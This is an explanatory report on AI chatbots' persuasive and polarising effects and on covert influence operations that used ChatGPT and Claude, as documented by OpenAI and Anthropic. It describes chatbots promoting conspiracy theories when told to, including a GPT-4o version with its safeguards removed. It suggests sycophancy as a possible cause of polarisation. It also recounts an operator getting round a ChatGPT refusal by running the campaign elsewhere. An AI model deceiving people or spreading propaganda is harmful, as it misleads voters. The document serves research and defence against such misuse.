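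The baseline was a chatbot that shared both the participant's party and opinion. Compared with this, talking to a chatbot that supported the opposing party but agreed with the participant on the issue reduced affective polarisation by 5.29 points, against a starting average of 47.5. Talking to one that shared the participant's party but disagreed on the issue reduced it by 3.12 points, mainly by making people feel less warmly towards their own party. Participants' positions on the issue hardly changed.

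The effects on affective polarisation had disappeared at a follow-up at least four weeks later. The study also had no group that skipped the political conversation, so part of the difference may come from the baseline chatbot making people more partisan. A covert operator could reverse the technique by creating fake opponents who are as unpleasant as people expect. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) also reports less hostility between partisans after contact with AI.

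In a 2024 study in *Science*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues trained a language model to mediate group discussions and help people who disagree find common ground. The model drafted a statement from the group members' opinions and revised it after they criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their views tended to converge. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which only has to satisfy its user, a mediator of this kind has to satisfy people with opposing views.

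Ordinary conversations with chatbots don't seem to have the same effect. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared them with deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six current models, which had no instructions to persuade. They discussed some of 65 proposals taken from four earlier polls of this kind, on subjects such as taxes, energy and voting rules. A control group discussed travel instead.

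On average, the chatbot conversations moved opinion in similar directions to the deliberative polls. But the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the conversations widened it by 0.03 points, a change indistinguishable from zero. The standard deviation of people's opinions, which measures how spread out they are, rose by 0.11 on the political questions and 0.10 on questions about AI. That rise was not significantly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07), so the experiment is weak evidence that chatbots widen divisions and somewhat better evidence that they don't narrow them as deliberative polls do. The researchers suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, but they didn't test this. Another possibility is that people need to hear from actual opponents.

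### Conspiracy theories

Some political divisions rest on disagreement about what happened. Costello and others reported in 2024 that a conversation with AI could durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories, which suggested that chatbots might help restore a shared set of facts. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, that chatbots can increase belief in conspiracy theories about as effectively as they can reduce it.

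Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed, belief started at about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. It fell by 12.1 points when the chatbot argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued in favour, leaving the two groups about 26 points apart. The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted the theories just as readily and had similar effects.

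When GPT-4o was told to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote the theories fell sharply to 4.6 points, while its ability to reduce belief in them remained at 11.0. GPT-5.2, a newer model, refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy theory. In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the chatbot's false claims brought belief below its starting level.

A company can build these safeguards into its own products, but a propagandist with a freely available model can leave them out and won't send a correction afterwards. Participants had picked theories they were unsure about, so the experiments don't show that a chatbot could win over people who firmly reject a theory.

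### Polarisation outside experiments

None of these studies shows that AI-made content has raised polarisation in a real population. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) comes closest. It reports that ideological and affective polarisation can diverge as generative AI becomes more common in online discussion. Tools such as ChatGPT may deepen ideological divisions by reinforcing existing viewpoints, while making exchanges more civil.

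People's posts are an uncertain guide to what they think, especially if a chatbot helped write them. Someone who asks ChatGPT to tidy up a comment may sound more one-sided and more polite, even if their views and their feelings about other people haven't changed.

Affective polarisation in the United States was rising long before generative AI, so a further rise wouldn't show that AI was responsible. To test that, researchers would need to compare similar people who saw different amounts of AI-made content. Piccardi and colleagues' browser extension could in principle hide AI-written posts from a random half of its users, but it would first have to recognise them reliably.

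## From experimental effects to effects on an electorate

Persuasion experiments guarantee exposure and usually ask for opinions straight away, so their results need several adjustments before they apply to a whole electorate. A simple formula covers the main ones:

*average shift = share of people reached × effect per person reached × share of the effect that lasts − what opposing messages undo*

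When the formula is used to estimate votes, the effect per person has to be a net change in votes, meaning the percentage of people reached who switch to a candidate minus the percentage who switch away. A rise in how much people like a candidate can't go into the formula directly.

### Three worked examples

Suppose that 10 million people vote. The figures below are guesses, loosely based on the experiments, that show how the terms interact.

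| | Covert social media campaign | A campaign's own chatbot | Slanted assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of voters reached | 10% | 1% | 30% |
| Effect per person reached, in points | 0.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Share that lasts until election day | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Shift before opposition, in points | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Undone by opposing messages, in points | 0 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| Average shift, in points | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.20 |
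| Net number of voters who switch | 1,000 | 1,500 | 20,000 |

The covert campaign is too small to draw a response from opponents, but its posts barely affect the people who see them. Even if every voter saw them, the shift would be only 0.1 points.

The campaign's chatbot is limited by how few voters talk to it. Doubling its persuasiveness would raise the shift, before accounting for opposition, from 0.02 to 0.04 points, while getting 10% of voters to talk to it would raise the shift to 0.2 points.

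Much of the population already uses the slanted assistant, and 30% of voters ask it about the election, so the result depends on the effect per person. If that effect were 0.2 points instead of 2, the shift could not exceed 0.03 points. The 2-point figure is also the least certain in the table, because Fisher and colleagues' experiments with slanted chatbots did not measure vote choice.

A voter who switches between the two leading candidates changes the gap between them by two votes, so the slanted assistant would change it by 40,000 votes, or 0.4 points, which could decide a close race. In Florida in 2000, George W. Bush won by 537 votes out of about 6 million, and even the covert campaign's 0.01-point shift would have changed the gap by about 1,200 votes. But many other small influences could also have reversed a result that close, and an operator can't know in advance which race will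 be that close.

Researchers would probably miss shifts of this size. In an evenly divided electorate, a simple experiment would need nearly a million people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting 0.2 points, although data on how people voted before would reduce that number. Failing to detect an effect on an election therefore doesn't prove there was none, and a claim that AI swung a very close election is almost impossible to test.

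### Exposure and persuasiveness

In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Tappin (2025) argues that researchers focus too much on how persuasive digital content is and too little on how many people see it. Tappin, who co-wrote several of the chatbot experiments, accepts that both matter in principle. In practice, widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

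Suppose a typical post reaches 1,000 people and persuades one of them. A post three times as persuasive would persuade three people in an audience of the same size. A typical post that reaches 100,000 people would persuade 100.

Content that spreads widely may be somewhat less persuasive. *Ad Virality and Ad Persuasiveness* (Tucker, 2012) estimated that video ads with a million more views were on average 10% less persuasive. The extra views more than made up for this until an ad had reached between 3 and 4 million views. These were commercial ads, and political content may behave differently.

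Tappin's argument is strongest when audiences differ in size. It is weaker for a popular assistant, because a slanted answer and a neutral one would reach the same users, so the slant's effect would depend on how persuasive it is.

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* identifies reaching people and holding their attention as the main obstacle for AI misinformation. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Nyhan, Pan and colleagues expect most people to go on consuming little political news even if AI use becomes widespread. They think AI will mostly reinforce existing habits, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve at scale. They expect larger political effects from AI helping groups with few resources to produce content and monitor people, and from governments that control AI development building their preferred narratives into the technology.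 These are forecasts, but technology built by governments in this way would closely resemble the slanted assistant in the table.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the cost of exposure. They separate two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. In survey experiments on acceptance, they found chatbots running on two Claude models about as persuasive as videos of human advocates. In the first experiment, both raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 points immediately, and the effect was about 5 points five weeks later.

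Chen and colleagues then estimated what it would cost to reach people outside a survey. For ads, they asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners what percentage of the experimental effect an unskippable YouTube ad would have. The median answer was 14%, and the range was 1% to 60%. The researchers used 1%, which reduces the lasting effect from 5 points to 0.05. For chatbots, they bought Meta ads inviting people to talk to one, with and without a $1 payment, and calculated the cost of recruiting people on Prolific.

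| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect, in points | Cost per vote | Possible scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 | 21,000 votes from 42 million viewers |
| Chatbot, Meta ad without payment | $3.68 | 5 | $74 | No estimate |
| Chatbot, Meta ad with payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 | 57,000 votes if 130 million adults see the ad |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 | 5,500 votes from 110,000 users |

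A "vote" here means one more person who supports a policy, which is usually easier to win than a vote for a candidate.

Chatbots look cheaper than the ad mainly because Chen and colleagues cut the ad's effect by 99% and did not reduce the chatbot's. If the ad instead kept 14% of its effect, the experts' median answer, it would cost about $7 per vote. If the chatbot also kept only 14%, it would cost roughly $340 to $530 per vote.

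Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may overstate the chatbot's effect, because the conversations suggested that people on Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people on Meta. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, adds that people may see a chatbot as more neutral when it is part of a scientific study. However, someone who chooses to talk to a chatbot probably pays more attention than someone waiting for an ad to end. Reducing both estimates by the same proportion may therefore understate the chatbot's effect, and we can't tell from these estimates which method is cheaper.

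The response to the Meta ads is more informative. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad that offered payment, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Even if half of all American adults saw the ad and responded at that rate, 57,000 votes would be an average shift of only 0.04 points among those who saw it.

That total is still larger than the estimate for a month of YouTube ads, which fits poorly with Chen and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary campaigning is much easier to scale. But the response rate would probably fall as the ad spread, and the researchers note that people may respond more readily to a university than to other advertisers.

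On the tuition question, Chen and colleagues found in their 2026 experiments that newer models had about 1.5 times the effect of a campaign ad. An improvement of that size would cut the chatbot's cost per vote by about a third, but it wouldn't make anyone more likely to start a conversation. Some people may also object to political outreach by AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most experiments leave aside whether people regard it as legitimate.

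### Assistants that people already use

All of this assumes the chatbot has to find an audience. As Hackenburg and colleagues note in their comparison of AI with expert persuaders, hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, including about politics. Anyone who controls an assistant's answers, or slants them from outside, can reach this audience without paying for ads. But the number of users overstates the political reach, because many of them rarely or never ask about politics.

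Opposing messages may also offset less of an AI assistant's effect than of a campaign chatbot's. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that if rival campaigns' chatbots cancel each other out, influence could pass to the companies that build the models, which decide what positions the models will argue for.

There is little direct evidence on how much everyday use of AI changes opinions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence on AI persuasion in real-world settings as limited. It also warns that AI content could become more persuasive as people depend more on AI systems, or as developers train these systems on users' feedback.

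### Decay and repetition

The long-run effect of an assistant depends on how quickly opinions drift back and whether later conversations add to earlier ones. Researchers know more about the drift. In several chatbot experiments, between a third and two-fifths of the effect remained after about a month, and about 14% remained after 5 to 10 months in Hackenburg and colleagues' policy debates.

For ordinary media, *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of a short article or video clip could last for about a week. In one earlier study they review, effects halved over ten days and then held steady for up to a month. In others, including research on campaign ads, they faded fairly quickly, leaving only a small remainder. Baum and colleagues suggest that effects fade sooner on subjects on which people keep encountering conflicting information.

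They also tried to measure whether the effects of repeated messages accumulate. In November 2017 they recruited 7,393 Americans for three surveys a week apart, and had some of them read articles for or against legalising marijuana in one or both of the first two surveys. They concluded that a reliable test would need an unrealistically large number of participants, because it would have to detect whether a second article works differently on people who have read a first one. That difference is likely to be much smaller than the effect of a single article.

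The missing evidence matters a great deal for assistants. Suppose each conversation adds 1 point and 40% of any effect remains after a month. With one conversation a month, the effect levels off at about 1.7 points, which is 1 / (1 − 0.4). With one a week and a constant rate of decay, about 81% of the effect remains by the next conversation, and the effect levels off at about 5 points. If each new conversation instead only restores what has faded, the effect never exceeds 1 point, however often people use the assistant.

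The few experiments on repetition suggest diminishing returns. Baum and colleagues cite one in which a second exposure to partisan articles added less than the first, and another suggesting that repetition may add nothing. Yet observational studies link regular use of partisan media to changes in opinions and votes that are hard to reconcile with the small effects of single exposures. Part of that link probably exists because people choose media they already agree with.

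Repetition can even backfire. In an experiment described by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, researchers repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. People with an unfavourable view of scientific authority found the messages harder to understand and more exhausting, and became less likely to support measures against climate change, while those with a favourable view became more likely to support them. Heavy repetition could therefore divide an electorate further while barely changing its average opinion. An AI assistant may be less tiring than a repeated message because it can offer a new argument each time.

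### Small groups, elites and turnout

High reach is easier in a small electorate. Reaching 10% of 10 million voters takes a million conversations, but reaching 10% of the 2,000 people who choose a party's local candidate takes only 200. With the chatbot figures from the table (a 5-point effect, of which 40% lasts), those 200 conversations would switch four votes and change the gap by eight. An operator could afford that many conversations, but they would change the result only if the contest were extremely close.

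The formula also gives everyone equal weight, so it misses operations aimed at people whose decisions affect many others. In a parliament split by a single vote, persuading one member can change the law without changing public opinion. However, the large chatbot experiments tested paid members of the public, and politicians and journalists may be harder to persuade. Many also have staff or colleagues who check what they hear.

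Turnout may be a better target than vote choice, since the chatbots in Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments mainly got existing supporters to act. The researchers suggest that the main obstacle may be getting people to engage, rather than choosing the right technique. An open campaign often knows who its supporters are, and they have more reason than opponents to answer its messages. However, it would have to turn out two extra supporters to change the margin as much as it would by persuading one of its opponent's voters to switch.

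## Reports on covert operations that used AI models

The worked example used a guess, 10% of voters, for the covert campaign's reach. Since 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have described real operations that used their models. Their reports contain little evidence on persuasion, but they are useful for learning what operators do with AI and how widely the output spreads.

### How investigators find operations

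A social media company usually notices an operation once its posts are circulating. As Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains, a company that runs a language model may notice one earlier, while the operators are still choosing targets and drafting material. However, the company cannot see what happens to that material once someone copies it elsewhere, so its investigators have to search the internet for posts that match the model's output and ask other companies what they know.

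Some investigations start with a tip from another organization. Meta alerted OpenAI to a pro-Russian operation in Africa, OpenAI alerted Anthropic to one in Kenya, and the research group All Eyes on Wagner alerted Anthropic to a Russian operator in the Central African Republic.

Outside researchers can't see users' prompts, so they look for accounts and websites that behave alike. According to an account quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AI-Enabled Influence Operation Against Iran* (2025), Darren Linvill's team at Clemson University found 37 suspicious X accounts and referred the network to the research group Citizen Lab. Anthropic used similar clues to connect about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The operators had registered the sites' domains over ten weeks and hosted them together. One day in September 2025, the sites published almost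 identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI and Anthropic grade most operations on the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. Nimmo later worked on such cases at Meta and OpenAI. The scale has six categories:

1. The material stays in one community on one platform.
2. It spreads to several communities on one platform, or to several platforms without reaching new communities.
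3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media pick it up.
5. Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It leads to a change of policy or some other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

The grade records the furthest point the material reached. It doesn't measure how many people saw the material or whether they believed it.

Companies also seem to apply the scale unevenly. Anthropic put a Bangladeshi fake-news operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, although it found no evidence of a wider audience. It put a network of about a thousand fake accounts aimed at Malaysia in Category Two because the accounts used several platforms without reaching real communities. By that standard, the Bangladeshi operation arguably belongs in Category Two.

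Follower counts can also be misleading. In one operation, OpenAI found an X account with 17,000 followers that had posted for three days in 2014 and then not again until 2024. The operators had probably taken over someone else's account and inherited an audience that had not chosen to follow them.

### "Dark Clark" in Latin America

OpenAI's October 2026 report describes the Russian group behind the Social Research Center, which recruited unwitting researchers in Latin America. OpenAI calls the operation "Dark Clark", after the centre's invented head, Mia Clark. According to Antoniuk, the centre presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America.

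The group used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to its superiors (NPR, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026). Some of these reports discussed pay, hiring and dismissals. OpenAI therefore thinks the group controlled the centre and wasn't just observing it (Johnson, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, 2026).

Forgeries made up a smaller part of the AI work. The operators had ChatGPT write fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings. One recording appeared to capture Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the group released a recording of a supposed water-company employee, who said the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this.

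The group's most far-reaching success may not have required AI. In internal reports, the operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed that one school had held such an event. After a Polish outlet reported on it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning professed supporters of Bandera from entering the country.

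Researchers use the term narrative laundering for passing a claim through seemingly independent sources until its audience can no longer see where it came from. The Peruvian case is unusual because the operators hid their role in an event as well as the origin of a claim. A journalist could describe the school activity accurately without knowing that Russians had arranged it. However, the evidence that they arranged it comes partly from their own reports, and OpenAI found that they had taken credit for other events they had no part in.

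OpenAI did not identify the group's employer. The operators asked ChatGPT about Politology, a successor to the Wagner Group's influence operations, far more often than about any other Russian organisation. Their focus on Politology suggests a connection but could also reflect interest in a competitor.

Linvill told NPR that using AI as a shortcut had helped get the operators caught. They could have written most of their reports in an ordinary word processor without giving OpenAI a copy.

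### The journalists of "Bogus Bylines"

AI was more useful to the Iranian operation that OpenAI calls "Bogus Bylines". Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their long articles and write pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished almost 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026, mainly on the war between the United States and Iran. Linvill thinks AI made the writing authentic enough to get past editors, and that an Iranian operation would have found this much harder a few years ago.

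A count of these placed articles overstates how many editors the operation fooled. The Middle East Monitor, based in the UK, ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists, but another persona posted on Daily Kos, an American site, in a section where anyone can publish without prior review.

The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few views or replies. The articles often drew little reaction too. Antoniuk reports that one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but that is its potential audience, and nobody has published figures for how many people read the articles. OpenAI thinks the operation resembled a commercial service but could not identify who ran or paid for it.

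### The Burke Institute's borrowed scholars

The International Burke Institute, the fake think tank that Meta described, relied more on copying than on AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the institute's promoters used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts linking to its website. They also asked ChatGPT to remove any sign that they were Russian. None of the website's articles came from OpenAI's models. Investigators sampled 36 of them and found that 34 were copied from other publications, some with the wrong author named.

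Other articles appeared to be machine translations. One called Germany's former "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", using a word for traffic light found in several Slavic languages.

Meta, however, found AI-generated photographs and videos of the network's invented people. Each company's findings covered only part of the network's use of AI.

Journalists checked some of the institute's claims. For *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) contacted people the institute listed as experts. Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington University said she had no association with it, and another listed author hadn't known the site was using her name. Two others had died before the institute was founded. UNICEF denied being a partner, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed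 reputations*.

The institute insists that it is genuine. Denials from the people it named are good evidence that it misused their names, but the evidence of Russian control comes mainly from account data that only the companies hold. OpenAI also couldn't determine how the operators were connected to a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences.

### Chinese accounts in American debates

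OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns that probably originated in China. In the first, "Data Center Bandwagon", operators posed as Americans and generated comments and comic strips blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. They posted these on X with links to genuine news stories. They also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins, and had it edit a plan for building credible Facebook personas and keeping backup accounts. OpenAI thinks they worked for a private technology company with Chinese provincial governments as clients.

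The second campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons that criticised American trade and technology policy. The operators specified that the cartoons should show Donald Trump but not Xi Jinping. Related X accounts falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen, though OpenAI's models had not generated those posts.

Neither campaign attracted much attention. OpenAI was investigating claims about itself and about data centres, which it needs for its business, so it had an interest in linking such criticism to a foreign government. That doesn't make its findings wrong, but fake accounts complaining about electricity bills aren't evidence of whether data centres raise them. OpenAI acknowledges that the operators exploited concerns people already had.

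### "Cyber special operations"

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a much larger Chinese effort. As CyberScoop points out, the evidence came from a single ChatGPT account, whose user had links to Chinese law enforcement. The user had ChatGPT edit status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese government. The reports mentioned 300 operators in one province, similar teams in other provinces and thousands of accounts.

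In October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to edit a report on a campaign that closely followed that plan. OpenAI's investigators found a hashtag from the report on several websites, which suggests that the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT.

The campaign had little visible effect. Its most popular YouTube video that OpenAI found had four views, and its most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. According to the user, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in its first few days, so the surviving posts may understate its reach. But the unit's wider work also did poorly. By the user's own figures, fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms (less than 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments.

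Harassment, which only has to reach one person, may have worked better. The user said operators had provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but it found that X had restricted his account and that searches for his name returned impostors. The user also described a fake obituary for another dissident, Jie Lijian. Voice of America had reported in 2023 that such obituaries were spreading online.

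The operators had good reason to exaggerate, since their reports went to people who could judge their work. Dark Clark's staff had a similar incentive, as do firms that sell influence to clients. The company behind the Malaysian network built a dashboard that showed millions of likes and views generated by the company's own fake accounts. It once requested a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. An operation's internal reports are good evidence of what its staff were trying to do, but much weaker evidence of what they achieved.

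### Operations that automate more of the work

Most of these operators gave a model separate tasks and decided for themselves what to do with the results. An influence-for-hire service that Anthropic exposed in 2025 gave the model more control. According to Candid.Technology, the service ran more than 100 personas, and Claude both wrote for them and decided when they should comment on, like or share other people's posts. A human account manager would normally make those decisions. Delegating them isn't enough to show that the service reached the third level of Schroeder and colleagues' ladder, which requires agents to change their messages or targets in response to results.

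Anthropic found other forms of automation in 2026. In Bangladesh, one person used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to request batches of 15 headlines, 3 invented stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. A second program scheduled the finished videos on YouTube. This saved a lot of labour, but the program followed a fixed routine, much like a traditional botnet.

Another operation, which Anthropic links to an exiled opposition group called the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, was more like the chatbot experiments. The operators had an AI agent read about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts and imitate him. They then used it to discuss politics with his contacts, who apparently didn't know the account was AI-assisted. Such a persona starts with the trust of people who know the person it imitates, which most fake accounts lack. But Anthropic has no evidence on whether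 it changed anyone's opinion, and a human committee still had to approve the operation's content.

Operators also use AI for office work. The Russian operator in the Central African Republic, who ran content for a local radio station, had Claude draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Claude also wrote criteria for scoring employees' articles and, once the operators had scored them, recommended whom to keep and whom to dismiss. Delegating these tasks to AI lets a small staff run a larger organisation, though it doesn't make the propaganda more persuasive.

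### Leaked plans

Leaked documents can reveal systems that investigators haven't found in use. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, that set out a system for monitoring online debate, profiling individuals and writing posts for realistic fake personas. The documents also indicated that GoLaxy had gathered information on more than 100 members of the US Congress. The researchers believed that the company had already worked on campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan, which it denied. Collecting data on American politicians doesn't show that GoLaxy ran a campaign against them, and the files alone can't establish that the personas worked as described.

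In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it linked to S2T, a surveillance company. The user had been sorting social media users by location and political leaning, and had prepared more than 255 fake accounts. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories had reported on an S2T brochure found among leaked files from the Colombian military. The brochure advertised fake accounts that could infiltrate private WhatsApp and Telegram groups, followed by attempts to break into members' devices. Anthropic found no evidence that the user had infiltrated groups or attacked devices, so only the early stages of the advertised service are known to have run on Claude.

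### Real outlets and fake accounts

Material that real outlets published generally received higher grades than material that stayed on fake accounts. Three cases from OpenAI's February report help with the comparison:

- Supporters of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, used ChatGPT to translate articles and write comments about his case.
- A Russian operator wrote for African news sites as "Dr Manuel Godsin", an academic who doesn't seem to exist.
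- Users linked to Rybar, a Russian network, generated posts for its own channels and for accounts with no declared connection to it.

| Operation | Where its material went | Category |
|---|---|---|
| "Tech and Tariffs" | X, with little or no engagement | 1 |
| LKM Company | At least 8,913 articles on its own sites, with little engagement | 2 |
| Burke Institute | Posts with few views, and Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
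| Rybar | X and Telegram, including a channel with 1.4 million subscribers | High 3 |
| Rudnev campaign | Small Facebook pages and regional news sites in Argentina | Low 4 |
| "Manuel Godsin" | Small Facebook pages and African news sites | Low 4 |
| "Bogus Bylines" | About a dozen news and opinion outlets | 4 |
| "Dark Clark" | News reports, official denials and a politician's response | 5 |

The scale partly produces this pattern, because an operation reaches Category Four once mainstream media carry its material, even if hardly anyone reads it. A Rybar post could easily reach more people than an article by "Godsin" and still receive a lower grade. But placement in a real outlet also helps an operation because readers may trust the outlet, and other journalists can cite it without encountering the operator.

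An existing audience also matters on social media. A user linked to Rybar generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. The tweets weren't identical, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but the difference in views is far too large to be explained by slightly better wording.

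Anthropic found that propaganda reached the widest genuine audiences when state media distributed it through radio and television. These broadcasters had audiences before they used language models, so although AI helps their writers produce more, those audiences would have received some version of the propaganda anyway. Anthropic couldn't determine how much of the Russian outlets' total output had involved Claude.

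### Operations that companies don't see or publish

All these cases come from operations that somebody detected and a company chose to describe. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found and aren't typical of misuse. Johnson reports that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rise above Category One or Two. Published cases can show that a technique exists, but not how common it is or whether it is spreading.

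The direction of the bias is hard to judge. Careful operators are more likely to escape detection, so the known cases may make operators look less competent than they are. But a successful operation attracts attention from journalists and governments, which makes it easier to find. Many small operations that failed unnoticed are probably missing from the known cases too.

Some misuse also looks like ordinary work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, that may be innocent or abusive depending on the context. A company might struggle to detect a propagandist who asks only for translations and never mentions the campaign.

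Companies also see only what happens on their own services. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a returning Russian operation that made videos with other companies' AI tools, and the operator behind "Manuel Godsin" appears to have used Google's Gemini for images. The largest gap is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers without sending prompts to the developer. The user who edited the "cyber special operations" reports said teams had tried the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. An operator who can run such a model has little reason to give an American company a record of the campaign, so the operations that rely most on AI could be among the hardest for these companies to see.

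Companies also have commercial and political reasons for publishing. A report on a banned network advertises the company's safety work, and some reports present American AI as a defence against authoritarian states. Outsiders can check whether an article appeared or an official issued a denial, but they usually can't see the prompts, so they have to rely on the company's account of what the model did. Material that remains online is easier to study independently, as researchers have done with DCWeekly, a Russian-linked news site that adopted AI.

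## What was published, who saw it and what happened in elections

A Russian operation ran DCWeekly, a website that looked like an American news site, with a professional template and invented journalists. Its operators mixed a dozen or more invented stories with large numbers of ordinary articles taken from elsewhere. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated the invented story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts.

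### A propaganda site before and after AI

The site is useful to researchers because its operators switched to AI almost overnight. Until September 2023 they copied articles word for word, mainly from The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and the Russian broadcaster RT, sometimes replacing the original outlet's name with their own. From 20 September they used GPT-3 to rewrite articles, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. The published text sometimes included notes generated by the model, such as one stating that the article favoured Republicans and Trump. The operators also used the model to score possible source articles for importance, presumably to help them choose.

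Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, collected the 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. They found that it published 2.4 times as many articles a day after it switched to AI as it had before. They left the two months just before the switch out of this comparison because output had dropped sharply then, and including them would have exaggerated the increase.

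They also concluded that the site covered a wider range of topics. They used a statistical model to estimate how much of each article was about each of 28 topics, then calculated the entropy of those shares, which is zero for an article on a single topic and rises as the article is spread more evenly across topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This is an odd measure of a site's range because it averages the mixture within each article, so a site that published one single-topic article on each of the 28 topics would score zero.

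The change in sources is better evidence. Before the switch, the operators needed articles that already had the right slant, which limited them to a few hyperpartisan sites. Afterwards, they could take a story from a mainstream outlet, or a Russian one in translation, and have the model add the slant. The site also gave more attention to guns and crime, even when the researchers accounted for its coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. The researchers can't tell whether the operators intended this or it was a side effect of the new method.

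In the last part of the study, 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten that the site published before the switch and ten that it published afterwards. Readers found the site about equally credible in both periods (the difference was 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could easily be due to chance). The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those articles were copied from RT and The Gateway Pundit, so the test compares GPT-3 with those outlets' writers, who are probably more practised than the staff of a small covert site.

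The operators may have changed other things in September 2023, such as their staffing or budget, which could account for some of the extra output. The study also has no readership figures. Most of the additional articles probably served as background for the invented stories, and 2.4 times as much background doesn't necessarily lead 2.4 times as many people to believe those stories.

### More output, few reactions

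In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed nine influence operations for Graphika, a company that analyses online networks. They found that AI had made the operations faster and larger but that the content was mostly poor. CopyCop, a Russian-linked network that works much as DCWeekly did, set up more than 200 websites in 2025, and some of its articles and headlines contained AI prompts pasted in by mistake. Another network used AI to disguise articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN but left CGTN's logo on some of the pictures.

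Most of these operations got few likes, comments or shares from real users. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe each case separately, without a common measure of quality or reach, so their conclusion is a judgement, though a well-informed one. They also chose operations that other researchers had already documented, and clumsy operations are easier to document.

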